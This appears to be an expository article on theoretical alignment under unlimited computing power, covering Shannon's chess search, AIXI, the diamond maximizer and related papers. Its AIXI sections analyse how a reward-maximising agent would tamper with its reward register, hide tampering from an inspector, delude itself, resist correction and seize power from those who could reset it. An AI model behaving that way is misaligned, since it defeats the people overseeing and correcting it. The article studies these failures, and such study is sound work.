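# Could a Superintelligence Be Aligned Given Unlimited Computing Power?

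## What it means to solve alignment with unlimited computing power

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence pursue what people want. Most alignment research concerns machines that engineers have built or could soon build. A smaller and mostly theoretical literature asks whether anyone could write a program that, given unlimited computing power, would be both superintelligent (better than the best human minds in practically every field) and aligned. This hypothetical question is useful because it separates the problems that faster machines would solve from those they would not. Researchers usually explain the distinction with the history of computer chess.

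### Chess, from Poe to Deep Blue

In the 1830s Johann Maelzel exhibited the Turk, an automaton that appeared to play chess, in the United States. In *Maelzel's Chess-Player* (1836), Edgar Allan Poe correctly concluded that a person was hiding in the cabinet, partly because he believed no pure machine could play chess. He argued that a machine could do algebra because each step follows inevitably from the data, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the one before. Even if the automaton's own moves did, its opponent's free choices would keep interrupting the sequence. Poe thought this could be proved mathematically. Charles Babbage, whose calculating engine was Poe's example of what machinery can do, disagreed. According to Library of America (2018), Babbage lost two games to the Turk and was sure it was a hoax, but in his 1864 autobiography he still expected game-playing machines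 to arrive.

Claude Shannon, in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), gave the procedure that Poe could not imagine. List every legal move, then every reply to each, and so on until every line of play has ended. Every line does end, because the game is a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Give each final position P a value V(P): +1 if White has won, 0 for a draw, −1 if Black has won. Then work backward:

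- if White is to move, V(P) is the largest value among the positions White can reach;
- if Black is to move, V(P) is the smallest value among the positions Black can reach.

A machine that always moves to the position with the best value for its side plays perfectly. It doesn't need to predict the opponent's choice, because the search covers every choice the opponent could make. A deterministic procedure can therefore handle an opponent whose moves are not determined in advance, which Poe had declared impossible.

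No computer can search every possible line of a chess game. In 1950, Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, which gives roughly 10^3 possibilities for a move and its reply, and 10^120 lines over a game of forty moves. He wrote that a machine checking one line per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move, though his figures actually give about 10^106. When IBM's *Deep Blue* beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, it evaluated 200 million positions a second, about two hundred times the speed Shannon had supposed. Even at that rate, the full search would take about 10^104 years. Deep Blue instead searched part of the tree and estimated the worth of the positions where it stopped, an approach Shannon had also sketched. It also used ideas developed since 1950, such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot affect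 the choice of move.

An infinitely fast engine would not have helped Poe, because he could not have told it what to compute. IBM's Deep Blue team knew what to compute but lacked the computing power to do it. In the essay *Unbounded analysis*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a program that would work on an impossibly large computer an unbounded solution, and one that works on a real computer a bounded solution. Shannon had an unbounded solution to perfect chess. According to Yudkowsky, someone who cannot state even an unbounded solution is confused about the nature of the work.

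Shannon himself criticized a different argument of Poe's, that the Turk couldn't be a machine because it sometimes lost, whereas a true chess machine would always win. Shannon called this a non sequitur, which it is for any machine that someone might build. But Poe was nearly right about a machine with unlimited computing power, because full search never lets a won or drawn position get worse. His mistake was to apply a fact about unlimited computers to ones that could be built.

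### Agents, goals and specifications

In this literature, an agent is any system that takes in observations and chooses actions. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and adds in a footnote that the interests of other sentient beings should count too. Because "beneficial" is vague, a more usable definition ties it to particular people: an agent is aligned when its actions serve what the people it acts for want, or would want on reflection. The definition includes reflection because people often want things they would reject if they knew more.

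The usual way to write down a goal is a utility function, a rule U that gives each possible outcome a number. An agent with a utility function rates each action *a* by its expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is if the agent takes the action:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(outcome | *a*) × U(outcome)

and then picks the action with the highest rating. The formula looks like a complete recipe. Soares and Fallenstein point out that it leaves open which possible worlds the sum runs over, where the probabilities come from, and how to read a score off a model of the world.

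A description with no such gaps is an effective specification, meaning that a programmer could turn it into code without leaving any symbol undefined. In *Unbounded analysis*, Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who holds that a chess program should choose the move with the greatest ideal goodness, and who writes ideal goodness as a Greek letter to make the paper look formal. A programmer writes the code that displays the board and reads the user's moves, with random numbers as placeholders for the goodness of each move, but cannot write the missing module because nobody has worked out what the letter stands for. Shannon's V(P) does define ideal goodness, because the rules of chess fix its value at every position.

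The failure can be harder to spot, as in Yudkowsky's example of an agent whose actions might damage its own hardware. A theorist who has no account of such actions can write a formula for all the ordinary effects and add a term for "the expected utility of everything that changes or destroys the agent". The formula then covers every case, but nobody can compute it because the last term contains the whole unsolved problem. Yudkowsky calls this a residual term and suggests that a paper that was very easy to write may well contain one.

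### Two grades of unlimited computing power

"Unlimited" can mean two things, and some claims hold for only one of them. The weaker assumption is a vast finite computer, one that is far too large for physics to allow but that still performs a definite number of steps. Yudkowsky, in *Unphysically large finite computer* (2016), guesses that a clever civilization might get 10^100 computations out of this universe; 10^(10^100) would mean outrunning the decay of protons and the second law of thermodynamics. Shannon's search, with its 10^120 lines, already falls on the wrong side of that guess, and a vast finite computer would finish it. (The impossibility belongs to the procedure, though, and perhaps not to chess. Shannon put the number of distinct positions at roughly 10^43, and a program that valued each position once, instead of once for every line that passes through it, would need far fewer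 than 10^100 steps.)

The stronger assumption is a hypercomputer, an imaginary device that can answer questions no finite computer of any size can. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Suppose that some ordinary program H always answered correctly. Then someone could write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of what H predicts, running forever if H predicts that D stops and stopping if H predicts that D runs forever. H would be wrong about D, so H cannot exist. This argument does not depend on memory or speed, so a bigger computer does not help. A hypercomputer is simply assumed to give the right answer for ordinary programs. Yudkowsky notes in *Hypercomputer* (2016) that such a device still cannot solve the halting problem for programs that use the device, and that those require a stronger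 hypercomputer.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formula for an agent that pursues reward, needs a hypercomputer, while a cut-down version, AIXI-tl, needs only a vast finite computer. Nobody will own either machine, so the difference matters only in theory, where it affects what "program" means. A scheme for the finite computer is an ordinary program, while a scheme for a hypercomputer also relies on something no program can do. Yudkowsky also thinks that reducing the infinite case to a finite one may help, because infinite cases have mathematical pitfalls of their own.

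Both assumptions concern only computing power. Papers in this area often make other simplifying assumptions too, such as that the agent knows its environment perfectly, that the world doesn't change while the agent thinks, or that the agent sits outside the world and interacts with it only through inputs and outputs (the Cartesian boundary). *Unbounded analysis* classifies these as "unrealism" and treats them separately from unlimited computing power. An arbitrarily large computer, for example, can still be a physical object that somebody could unplug.

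### Why make the problem easier

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Fallenstein worked, chose its research problems by asking what would remain unsolved if the challenge were far simpler. This reasoning is an example of what mathematicians call relaxation.

1. The real problem is to find a program that is superintelligent, is aligned, and runs on a computer that someone can build. The relaxed problem drops the condition about the computer and keeps the other two.
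2. Whatever meets all three conditions also meets the first two. So every solution to the real problem is a solution to the relaxed one.
3. It follows that if the relaxed problem has no solution, the real one has none, and that if nobody can produce a solution to the relaxed problem, nobody can produce one to the real problem either.
4. Computing power costs nothing in the relaxed problem, so a shortage of it cannot be what stands in the way.
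5. Whatever does stand in the way is therefore a difficulty that more computing power will not remove, and any solution to the real problem has to get past it.

The logic is sound if we read the relaxation in the second step as allowing a designer to use unlimited computing power without requiring it. A system that is safe only because it is weak may become dangerous when its owners give it more hardware. This is not a counterexample, because the original program, with its limits written in, is still available as an answer.

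The third step is weak because engineers might train an aligned system even though nobody could have written a specification for it or explained why it works. Soares and Fallenstein grant that application came before theory in many fields, but they answer that some of the theory has to come first where a mistake could kill people. MIRI's post adds that trial and error is not adequate for a superintelligent agent. These replies rest on a judgment about acceptable risk that does not follow from the relaxation argument, which shows a gap in understanding but does not prove that practical attempts must fail.

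Nor does an unbounded solution guarantee a bounded one. The bounded solution may be decades away, as in chess, or may never come. Donald Hobson, in a comment on a post about these arguments, gave a more modest reason for wanting unbounded solutions anyway. He said they are easier to find, and that good finite algorithms tend to be similar to a neat infinite version. For example, brute-force search is simpler to think of than the methods that train neural networks.

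In the post *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth (2020), compared research to planning a drive across America, where one worries about the roads and ignores the petrol stations because they are everywhere. He argued that computing power and data are both growing fast, so researchers should likewise set aside problems that more of either would solve. To find the hard problems, he suggested imagining that the part of an AI that models the world makes the best possible predictions, and looking at what would still go wrong.

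A commenter, John Maxwell, objected that some failures might be quirks of one particular infinite algorithm. Wentworth agreed, and his caution applies to the whole field. A problem isn't necessarily hard just because one unbounded algorithm runs into it. If a designer can avoid the problem by using another algorithm, it was easy. A problem becomes a good candidate for a hard one only when nobody knows a way around it, even with unlimited data and computing power. It is still only a candidate because the evidence is a failure to find a solution, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many people have looked and for how long.

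Relaxing a problem can also make it too easy. One question in *Unbounded analysis* is how an agent could build a successor and be confident that it will keep the agent's goals. With unlimited computing power, the agent could simulate the successor exactly and see what it does. But an agent must be larger than any agent it simulates exactly, so this method works only for successors weaker than their makers, which leaves out the interesting case. Yudkowsky therefore restates the problem and requires the solution to allow a successor as strong as its maker.

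### What comes free and what does not

Suppose a box displays a picture and questions about it, scores the answers, and repeats. MIRI's post describes a program that would become very good at answering, given enough computing power. The program treats every possible computer program up to some length as a hypothesis about how the box works, discards the hypotheses that contradict its observations, and gives simpler ones more weight. It then goes through its available actions and takes those that the remaining hypotheses predict will score highest. It predicts, searches and plans by enumeration. MIRI's researchers held that, roughly speaking, the same method solves any problem that consists of earning a score.

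The box must be indestructible. If the program's actions can reach the inside of the box, the plan with the highest score is very likely one that pries it open and sets the score to the maximum. More computing power doesn't correct this, because the program is already doing what its designers specified, which was to get a high score, even though they wanted good answers.

This difficulty is easy to miss in chess, which Shannon chose partly because its rules precisely define both the legal moves and the goal, checkmate. A designer of an aligned agent starts with neither. Prediction can make up for the missing rules if the agent has enough data (Wentworth's argument assumes unlimited data as well, which unlimited computing power alone does not provide). It cannot make up for the missing goal in the same way. An unlimited predictor could forecast what any person would say if asked what they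 want, but somebody would still have to decide whom to ask, what to ask, under which circumstances, and what a machine should do with the answer. Several alignment proposals try to specify these details.

Five questions, then, apply to every scheme that someone offers as an answer.

1. Can anyone write it as a program? A scheme with an undefined symbol or a residual term fails here, and one that needs a hypercomputer passes only in the extended sense of "program".
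2. Can anyone obtain its inputs? A specification may be complete and still call for something that computation does not produce, such as an indestructible box or a full physical description of a human brain.
3. Would hitting its target be good? Strong search finds routes that designers did not think of. Soares and Fallenstein cite an experiment of 2002 by Bird and Layzell, in which a genetic algorithm, set to design an oscillating circuit, turned the tracks of the circuit board into a radio and picked up the oscillations of computers nearby. An unlimited search would find every such gap between the target and the wish behind it.
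4. Does it work when the agent is part of the world? A real agent runs on hardware that its own actions can alter or destroy, and a scheme may depend on a Cartesian boundary that no real agent has.
5. How strong is the argument that it works? Nobody can run an unbounded program to check, so mistakes that a test would expose can survive for years on paper. A theorem is better than a plausible story, as long as its assumptions describe the agent that someone means to build.

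## AIXI, an exact formula for an agent that pursues reward

MIRI's program for earning a high score from a box is an informal version of AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published in 2000 and developed in a 2005 book. AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards instead of instructions. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a numerical reward. Its only goal is to collect as much reward as it can.

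### The equation

Let aₜ be the action at step t, eₜ the percept that follows, rₜ the reward in that percept, and m the last step the agent cares about. AIXI chooses

aₜ = argmax{aₜ} Σ{eₜ} max{aₜ₊₁} Σ{eₜ₊₁} … max{aₘ} Σ{eₘ} (rₜ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

where the braces hold the variable that each operation runs over, and

ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all programs p that print e₁…eₘ when given a₁…aₘ.

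*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) presents both parts in a similar form. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out.

Each program p, written in some fixed programming language U, is a hypothesis about the environment. It reads the agent's actions and prints the percepts the agent would receive. It must print each percept before reading any later action, so that later actions cannot affect earlier percepts.

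Here ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits, and 2^(−ℓ(p)) is its weight. A ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1024, and an eleven-bit program has half that. The universal prior assigns each experience the sum of the weights of all the programs that fit it. Ray Solomonoff introduced this prior in 1964 as a general method of prediction. As in MIRI's program, a new percept eliminates every hypothesis it contradicts.

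This method learns fast when a short program produces the sequence. Suppose a predictor always guesses that the next bit will be the one with more weight behind it. Each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total starts at 1 or less, so after n mistakes at most 2^(−n) is left. But if a program of L bits is producing the sequence, its weight of 2^(−L) is never eliminated. So the predictor makes at most L mistakes, however long the sequence goes on.

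The alternating max and Σ form a search tree like Shannon's. On its own turns, the agent takes the best action. On the environment's turns, Shannon's chess program assumes the worst reply, whereas AIXI averages over the possible percepts according to their weights. Because later actions depend on earlier percepts, the value of an action includes the value of what the agent would learn from it. AIXI therefore runs an experiment whenever it expects what it learns to bring more reward than it gives up by experimenting.

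### The machine that AIXI needs

Finding ξ requires knowing which programs print a given sequence, but some programs run forever without printing anything more. A computer could add up the weights of the programs that have succeeded so far, and the total would only rise, but it could never determine how much weight was left to add. AIXI also has to compare such totals. Wyeth and Hutter note that exact AIXI may be as hard to compute as any problem in the class Δ⁰₃. Solving every problem in that class takes the stronger kind of hypercomputer, which can handle programs that use an ordinary hypercomputer.

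Hutter's bounded version, AIXI-tl, needs a vast but finite computer. It considers only programs of up to l bits that run for up to t steps per action. It treats these programs as candidate agents, whereas AIXI treats programs as hypotheses about the world. Each candidate outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward. AIXI-tl admits a candidate only if it finds a proof, within a length limit, that the candidate's estimates never exceed the reward AIXI's formula would predict for its behavior. It then runs every admitted candidate and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. This takes roughly t × 2^l steps per action, or about 10^310 steps if l is 1,000 and t is a billion.

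### When tampering pays

Suppose that AIXI sorts parcels. An inspector judges the work and types a score between 0 and 1 into a memory register, and AIXI's reward is whatever the register contains. So far nobody has touched the register except the inspector. Imagine that only two programs fit this history (really there would be infinitely many):

- The task program is 1,000 bits long and computes the reward from how well the parcels are sorted.
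- The register program is 1,003 bits long. It models the same warehouse but computes the reward from the contents of the register.

Their weights are 2^(−1000) and 2^(−1003), a ratio of 8 to 1, so the task program has probability 8/9 and the register program has probability 1/9. More honest work will not change these probabilities, because both programs predict every score correctly.

Suppose sorting earns 0.8 per step under either program. AIXI could instead write a 1 into the register. It would then earn 1 at every step under the register program, but 0 for each step it spent tampering under the task program. If AIXI had to commit to tampering permanently, its expected reward would be 1/9, or about 0.11, per step, so it would keep sorting. Tampering would earn more than sorting only if the register program's probability were above 0.8, as it would be if that program were three bits shorter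 than the task program instead of three bits longer.

But AIXI doesn't have to commit. It can write to the register once and see what happens. With N steps left, the two plans are worth:

- always sort: 0.8 × N
- try tampering once, then do whatever pays: (1/9) × N + (8/9) × 0.8 × (N − 1)

The trial is worth more whenever N is greater than 32. With 100 steps left, it is worth about 81.5, against 80 for honest work. In general, if honest work earns r per step and the register program is d bits longer, a trial pays when

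N > 2^d × r / (1 − r).

Each extra bit doubles the number of steps required. With a difference of 30 bits, the trial needs about 4.3 billion remaining steps. An agent that acts a thousand times a second takes that many steps in 50 days. The trial would succeed because the reward comes from the register. This would rule out the task program, and AIXI would have no further reason to sort parcels.

A threat can change the result. If the task program predicted that the inspector would notice and give AIXI no further reward, the trial would be worth only N/9 and AIXI would not attempt it. AIXI would still look for a way to tamper without the inspector noticing, and more computing power would make that search more thorough.

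### The delusion box

According to the reference entry *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel instead of doing what its users tried to train it to do. In 2011, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* generalized the argument by giving four agents modeled on AIXI a delusion box, a device that can rewrite an agent's observations before they reach it. The agent programs the box as part of each action, and the box initially leaves observations unchanged. The four agents differ only in what they maximize.

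| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward, which arrives with its observations | Sets every reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal that it recognizes by its observations | Fakes those observations if that is quicker than reaching the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
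| Knowledge-seeking | Eliminating hypotheses about its environment | Does not use it consistently, because faked observations reveal nothing about the world beyond the box |

Ring and Orseau derived a bound on when the reinforcement-learning agent starts using the box. If r is the average reward without the box, the agent starts by the time it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r) to the box's existence, which is 0.83 when r = 0.8. This is slightly above the 0.8 of the parcel example because the bound assumes the best case for honest behavior in a world without a box, a full reward of 1.

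They then let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code. In a simple case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and makes the box show a reward of 0. The reinforcement-learning agent can then get the maximum reward if and only if its code stays intact, so its best behavior is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. The agent therefore has a motive to resist correction, even though nobody designed it to have one.

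Ring and Orseau gave arguments for these results but proved only some of them, and their claim about the knowledge-seeking agent concerns a version that already knows its environment. They concluded that this agent may be the best suited to the real world. It keeps observing the real world, but its objective doesn't refer to anyone's interests, and an experiment that harms people can be very informative. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that agents can avoid self-delusion if their utility functions refer to a model of the world instead of to observations, but someone must then state a goal about the world.

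### Does the argument extend beyond AIXI?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent of any design would face the same choice if it learned about its goal from what it observes. When people send a large reward to show that they are satisfied, the agent may conclude that what satisfied them was the sending of the reward, and no observation can refute this. In the parcel example, a successful trial refutes the task program, while nothing that AIXI could see would refute the register program, because its reward is by construction whatever the register contains. The argument rests on six assumptions:

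1. The agent comes up with hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does, so it will think of the register.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts on them rationally.
3. It has no large built-in bias toward the hypothesis that its designers intended.
4. An experiment to tell the two hypotheses apart costs little, whichever is true.
5. If no theoretical argument could rule out some achievement, then an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably bring it about.
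6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win.

AIXI satisfies the first assumption because it considers every program, and the second because its formula correctly calculates the value of experiments given its beliefs. The third assumption corresponds to a small d in the parcel example, and the fourth to the single wasted step. The last two are about the world. They assume that some way of seizing the reward exists and that people will not manage to prevent it.

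Several of these assumptions can fail. The third is false for an agent that has seen nothing but chess positions. "The world is a chessboard and winning brings reward" is a far shorter program than one that describes the Earth and a computer on it where somebody is simulating chess, so d is enormous. This exception doesn't help much with a superintelligence that has to act in the real world, because its hypotheses must already describe the computer and the people around it. The fourth assumption fails for a myopic agent, which cares only about the next few steps. Even the parcel sorter has nothing to gain from a trial with fewer than 32 steps to go. Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia and other remedies, and their concerns about each.

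Some alignment researchers dispute that trained agents pursue reward. They say rewards shape an agent during training, but the agent may end up pursuing something else, much as a monk may refuse a drug he knows would feel wonderful because it would change what he cares about. Others reply that some tasks, such as playing a series of unfamiliar video games, require an agent to work out what earns reward as it goes along, so an agent that does well at them must be modeling where reward comes from. Either way, the objection does not apply to AIXI, which is defined as maximizing reward.

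de Font Reaulx proposed a different kind of agent in slides of 2026. On this view reward is evidence about value, as the image on the retina is evidence about distance. An agent that had manufactured its own reward would know that the evidence was misleading and would disregard it, as people disregard an optical illusion once they know how it works. This would prevent tampering if the agent already had the right idea of what the reward was evidence of. An agent that had to learn this from the rewards themselves would run into the ambiguity that Cohen and colleagues describe, so a designer would have to supply it, and AIXI has no place to put it.

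The six assumptions support the conclusion that the agent will interfere with its reward better than they support the conclusion that this will lead to catastrophe. The argument for catastrophe also depends on the claim that keeping control of the register for a long time means taking power from everyone who might reset it. That claim is plausible for an agent that maximizes total reward over a long future, since even a small reduction in the risk of a reset raises its expected reward, and it has no competing use for its resources.

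### The Cartesian boundary and the anvil problem

In the parcel example, AIXI's actions could affect the register but not the machine running AIXI. The formula draws this Cartesian boundary in every situation. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problem, compares AIXI to Alexei, a man playing a video game. He sees only the screen, touches only the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head without having to think about himself. A real agent is like Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same material, and can reason about and alter her own parts.

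The anvil problem is the best-known consequence. Suppose that AIXI controls a robot arm that can drop an anvil on the computer running AIXI. A hypothesis can include the arm, the anvil and the computer, and can correctly predict that the anvil will crush the computer. But it cannot express that AIXI then stops choosing actions, because each hypothesis is a program that receives actions from outside up to step m. The formula therefore still plans the best actions to take after the anvil lands. A short program that reads AIXI's percepts off a camera wire might keep reading the wire afterward. AIXI cannot correct the mistake from experience either, because it stops running when the computer is crushed.

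AIXI can represent an end to its percepts. Some of the programs it considers stop printing, so its probabilities for the next percept add up to less than 1. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that the missing probability can be interpreted as the agent's chance of dying. An agent that receives no more percepts earns no more reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as the paper assumes, this is as bad as the worst possible future. If they lay between −1 and 0, it would be as good as the best, and AIXI would favor it. Even so, AIXI could not connect the end of its percepts with damage to the computer that calculates its actions. It therefore could not foresee lesser damage either, such as a fault that left the computer running but made its choices worse.

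AIXI needs a hypercomputer to run, so none of its hypotheses, which are ordinary programs, can contain an exact copy of it. AIXI therefore cannot have a correct model of any world that includes such a copy.

### Attempts to put AIXI inside the world

The most direct fix is to let the agent predict its own actions and percepts together, as one sequence. Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail, and Wyeth and Hutter tested the assumption mathematically, calling the agent joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI takes its actions as given and learns only what follows from them, while joint AIXI also treats its actions as evidence. When it takes an action, it gives more weight to worlds in which an agent like itself would tend to take that action.

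Their negative result uses a very simple environment, which repeats each of the agent's actions back to it as the next percept. They proved that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never fully learns this rule. The probability it assigns to the true history falls toward zero, whereas ordinary AIXI's stays above a fixed level. This happens because the actions in that sequence follow no computable pattern, and joint AIXI's failure to predict them spoils its predictions of the percepts, even though each percept only copies the action before it.

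They also show that joint AIXI eventually learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions are, if it rescales the universal prior's probabilities for the next symbol to add up to exactly 1. Without rescaling, they can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop printing. Whether this result extends to environments with an element of chance is an open question. The negative result does not show that joint AIXI would behave badly, since an adversary picks the actions in the proof and the agent might never choose them itself.

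*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), another paper on agents that model themselves as part of their environment, adds a second reason for doubt. Joint AIXI's policy is probably too hard to compute to belong to the class of processes that joint AIXI considers, so its interaction with the world may fall outside that class even if the world is computable. The paper also points out that Wyeth and Hutter introduced joint AIXI to illustrate failures, not as a solution.

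Wyeth and Hutter prefer reflective AIXI, which MIRI researchers developed in 2015. Its hypotheses may consult a "reflective oracle", a device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The oracle avoids contradiction by answering some questions at random. The agent is then no harder to compute than the worlds it considers, so it can consider worlds that contain itself. A program can approximate such an oracle through a series of guesses that eventually settle, which is a better result than anyone has shown for the original AIXI. The main limitation is that reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it has no use for faster hardware or better code. The theory therefore doesn't cover how an agent should improve itself.

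None of these variants replaces reward with another goal. An agent that knew it was a physical machine would probably avoid the anvil, but it would also understand its reward register better. In Ring and Orseau's analysis, an agent whose code was open to attack learned to protect both its code and its delusion.

### The choice of programming language

AIXI's weights depend on the language U, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. The choice of language hardly matters for pure prediction, because a program can translate between any two languages, so changing the language adds only a fixed number of mistakes. Leike and Hutter proved that no such guarantee holds for AIXI.

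The main example is the dogmatic prior. It can be built for any computable policy π, meaning any program that specifies an action for every situation (such as "do nothing"). The construction uses a hypothetical world, Hell, that behaves as AIXI would otherwise expect while AIXI follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once AIXI deviates. The prior comes from choosing a language that gives Hell a weight of 1/2 and AIXI's original mixture of hypotheses a weight of ε/2, where ε is small. The argument has three steps.

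1. While AIXI follows π, Hell and the original mixture predict the same percepts, so the evidence never favors either. Hell keeps a probability of 1/(1 + ε), which is 99% if ε is 0.01.
2. If AIXI deviates, it earns nothing in Hell and at most 1 (on a scale where 1 means full reward forever) otherwise. The expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.
3. As long as π has an expected value above ε, following it is the only best action.

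AIXI therefore follows π unless π yields almost no reward, and it never finds out that Hell doesn't exist. By one measure, the rigged language is not very strange. With ε at 0.01, translating a program into it from the original language adds only seven bits, although a translation in the other direction has to include a description of π.

A bad prior can make AIXI perform poorly even at predicting bits, the task for which Solomonoff designed his method. Suppose each correct prediction earns a reward of 1 and π gets only every third bit right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior will earn an average of 1/3 per bit, less than it would by tossing a coin. An AIXI that looks only one step ahead avoids this problem, because later punishment cannot deter it. The indifference prior makes all actions equally good for an agent with a finite lifetime. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*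 (2016) adds a "Gödel prior", which prevents AIXI-tl from taking any action.

These results undermine the claim that AIXI is the best possible agent. One standard for this was Pareto optimality, which an agent meets if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy meets this standard, because for any policy there are environments that give it high reward and its rivals low reward. Another standard was a measure of intelligence that takes a weighted average of an agent's performance over all environments. AIXI gets the highest score if it uses the same language as the measure, but an AIXI with a badly chosen language can score close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

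They also regard the languages in their proofs as unnatural, and a designer is unlikely to choose one by accident. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural language. In the best-known attempt, in 2010, Markus Müller looked for a probability distribution that turned out not to exist. Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than seems best given its beliefs, which guarantees that its average performance approaches the best available in the long run. Such an agent sometimes has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the guarantee by falling into a trap, because the best performance available from inside the trap is poor.

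A designer could use a dogmatic prior to deter AIXI from leaving a safe policy, but would first need that policy as a program, and AIXI would then perform about as well as the program and no better. Cautious variants of AIXI try to get more from a similar idea. More modestly, the designer could pick a language in which the register program is long. In the parcel example, adding 40 bits means the agent makes its first trial only if more than four trillion steps remain. But the designer would have to do the same for every other way of gaining control of the reward, including those that only the agent has thought of. The universal prior also contains programs that simulate scheming agents, which might try to influence whoever relies on their predictions.

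### A precise misaligned agent

AIXI shows that a very capable general agent can be specified with every symbol defined. The designer chooses the language U, the last step m and the source of the reward, and the formula determines everything else. AIXI needs a hypercomputer, it assumes a boundary between agent and environment that no physical machine has, and its abilities depend on a reasonable choice of U. Within those limits, it is an exact procedure for general problem-solving, as Shannon's search was for chess.

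The formula also makes misalignment precise. We can predict that AIXI would seize its reward by comparing program lengths with the number of steps that remain, without guessing what machines are like. Anyone who disagrees can say which term is wrong.

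## The diamond maximizer, a simple goal in a world of unknown physics

An agent with a goal about the world in place of AIXI's reward would have no reward to tamper with. Human values are a poor first test of this idea because nobody can write them down. *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) therefore uses a much simpler goal. The problem is to write a program that, run on a vast but finite computer, would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond.

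### A goal that fits in a sentence

Yudkowsky counts a nucleus as carbon if it has six protons and any number of neutrons. A carbon atom counts as diamond for as long as it has covalent bonds (shared electrons) with exactly four other carbon atoms. The utility of a whole history of the universe is

U = Σ τᵢ, over all carbon atoms i,

where τᵢ is the total time that atom i spends in that state, as measured by a clock that moves with it. A one-carat diamond contains about 10^22 atoms, and nearly all of them have four carbon neighbors, so a carat that lasts a year adds about 10^22 atom-years.

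The definition doesn't have to match ordinary usage everywhere. Each molecule of neopentane, a gas, has one carbon atom bonded to four others, so a fifth of its carbon counts as diamond. This is harmless, because the agent would score almost five times as much by turning the same carbon into real diamond. Yudkowsky asks only that the definition be exact and that whatever maximizes it be something people would call diamond. Even that is easy to get wrong. His first version specified three neighbors instead of four, until a reader, Malcolm Ocean, queried it. Carbon atoms bonded to three others form graphite, so the agent would have filled the universe with graphite instead of diamond.

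The diamond example is useful because it removes the complexity of human values from the problem. If the problem is still hard, that complexity cannot be the only reason alignment is hard. Soares has long held the stronger view, restated in *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"*, that most of the difficulty lies in pointing a powerful mind at any target rather than in choosing the target.

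The full problem keeps many other difficulties, because the computer is a physical object inside the universe:

- The agent can alter itself, and it must keep its goal when it does.
- It must understand that damage to its computer affects its own choices (the anvil problem).
- It may build other agents to help it, and they must want diamonds too.
- It may meet agents that predict its choices and act on the predictions before it has chosen. If they are as large as it is, it cannot simulate them, so it has to reason about computations whose results it doesn't know.
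- It must work out the laws of physics from inside the universe, including which part of the universe is the agent.
- It must find diamonds in whatever model of the world it ends up with.

Yudkowsky also states an "unreflective" version, which removes most of the difficulties on this list. The agent runs on a hypercomputer behind a Cartesian boundary, in a universe where its choices matter only through their ordinary effects and nobody acts on predictions of them, so it doesn't need to reason about itself or guess the results of computations. Nobody had solved this version either, though Yudkowsky thinks it plausible that the main difficulty left is the last one on the list, finding the diamonds.

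### Why AIXI cannot simply want diamonds

In one sense, AIXI's reward is easy to replace. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to any continuous utility function over histories of actions and percepts, and proves that a best policy exists. Continuous means, roughly, that events far enough in the future make very little difference to the utility. A designer could therefore replace the reward with a score for how much diamond the images from AIXI's webcam show.

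The agent would then want pictures of diamonds. The Arbital article *Ontology identification problem* predicts that AIXI would build something to seize control of the webcam and show it such pictures. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent used its delusion box in the same way. A better image classifier would not help, because a good enough fake produces exactly the same image as a diamond.

Suppose the webcam faces the closed door of a vault. One of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that simulates a vault containing a kilogram of diamonds, and another simulates an empty vault. As long as the door stays shut, both predict the same images. A utility function over actions and percepts must give the two cases the same score, but a diamond maximizer has to prefer the full vault. Its utility function would have to depend on the programs' internal states.

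AIXI's formula never does this. It uses only each program's output, which the designer can interpret because it has the same format as the webcam's data. Nothing specifies what the rest of the program means. A program that predicts the webcam well may contain a model of every atom in the room, but the designer doesn't know how the program stores that model or where to find it.

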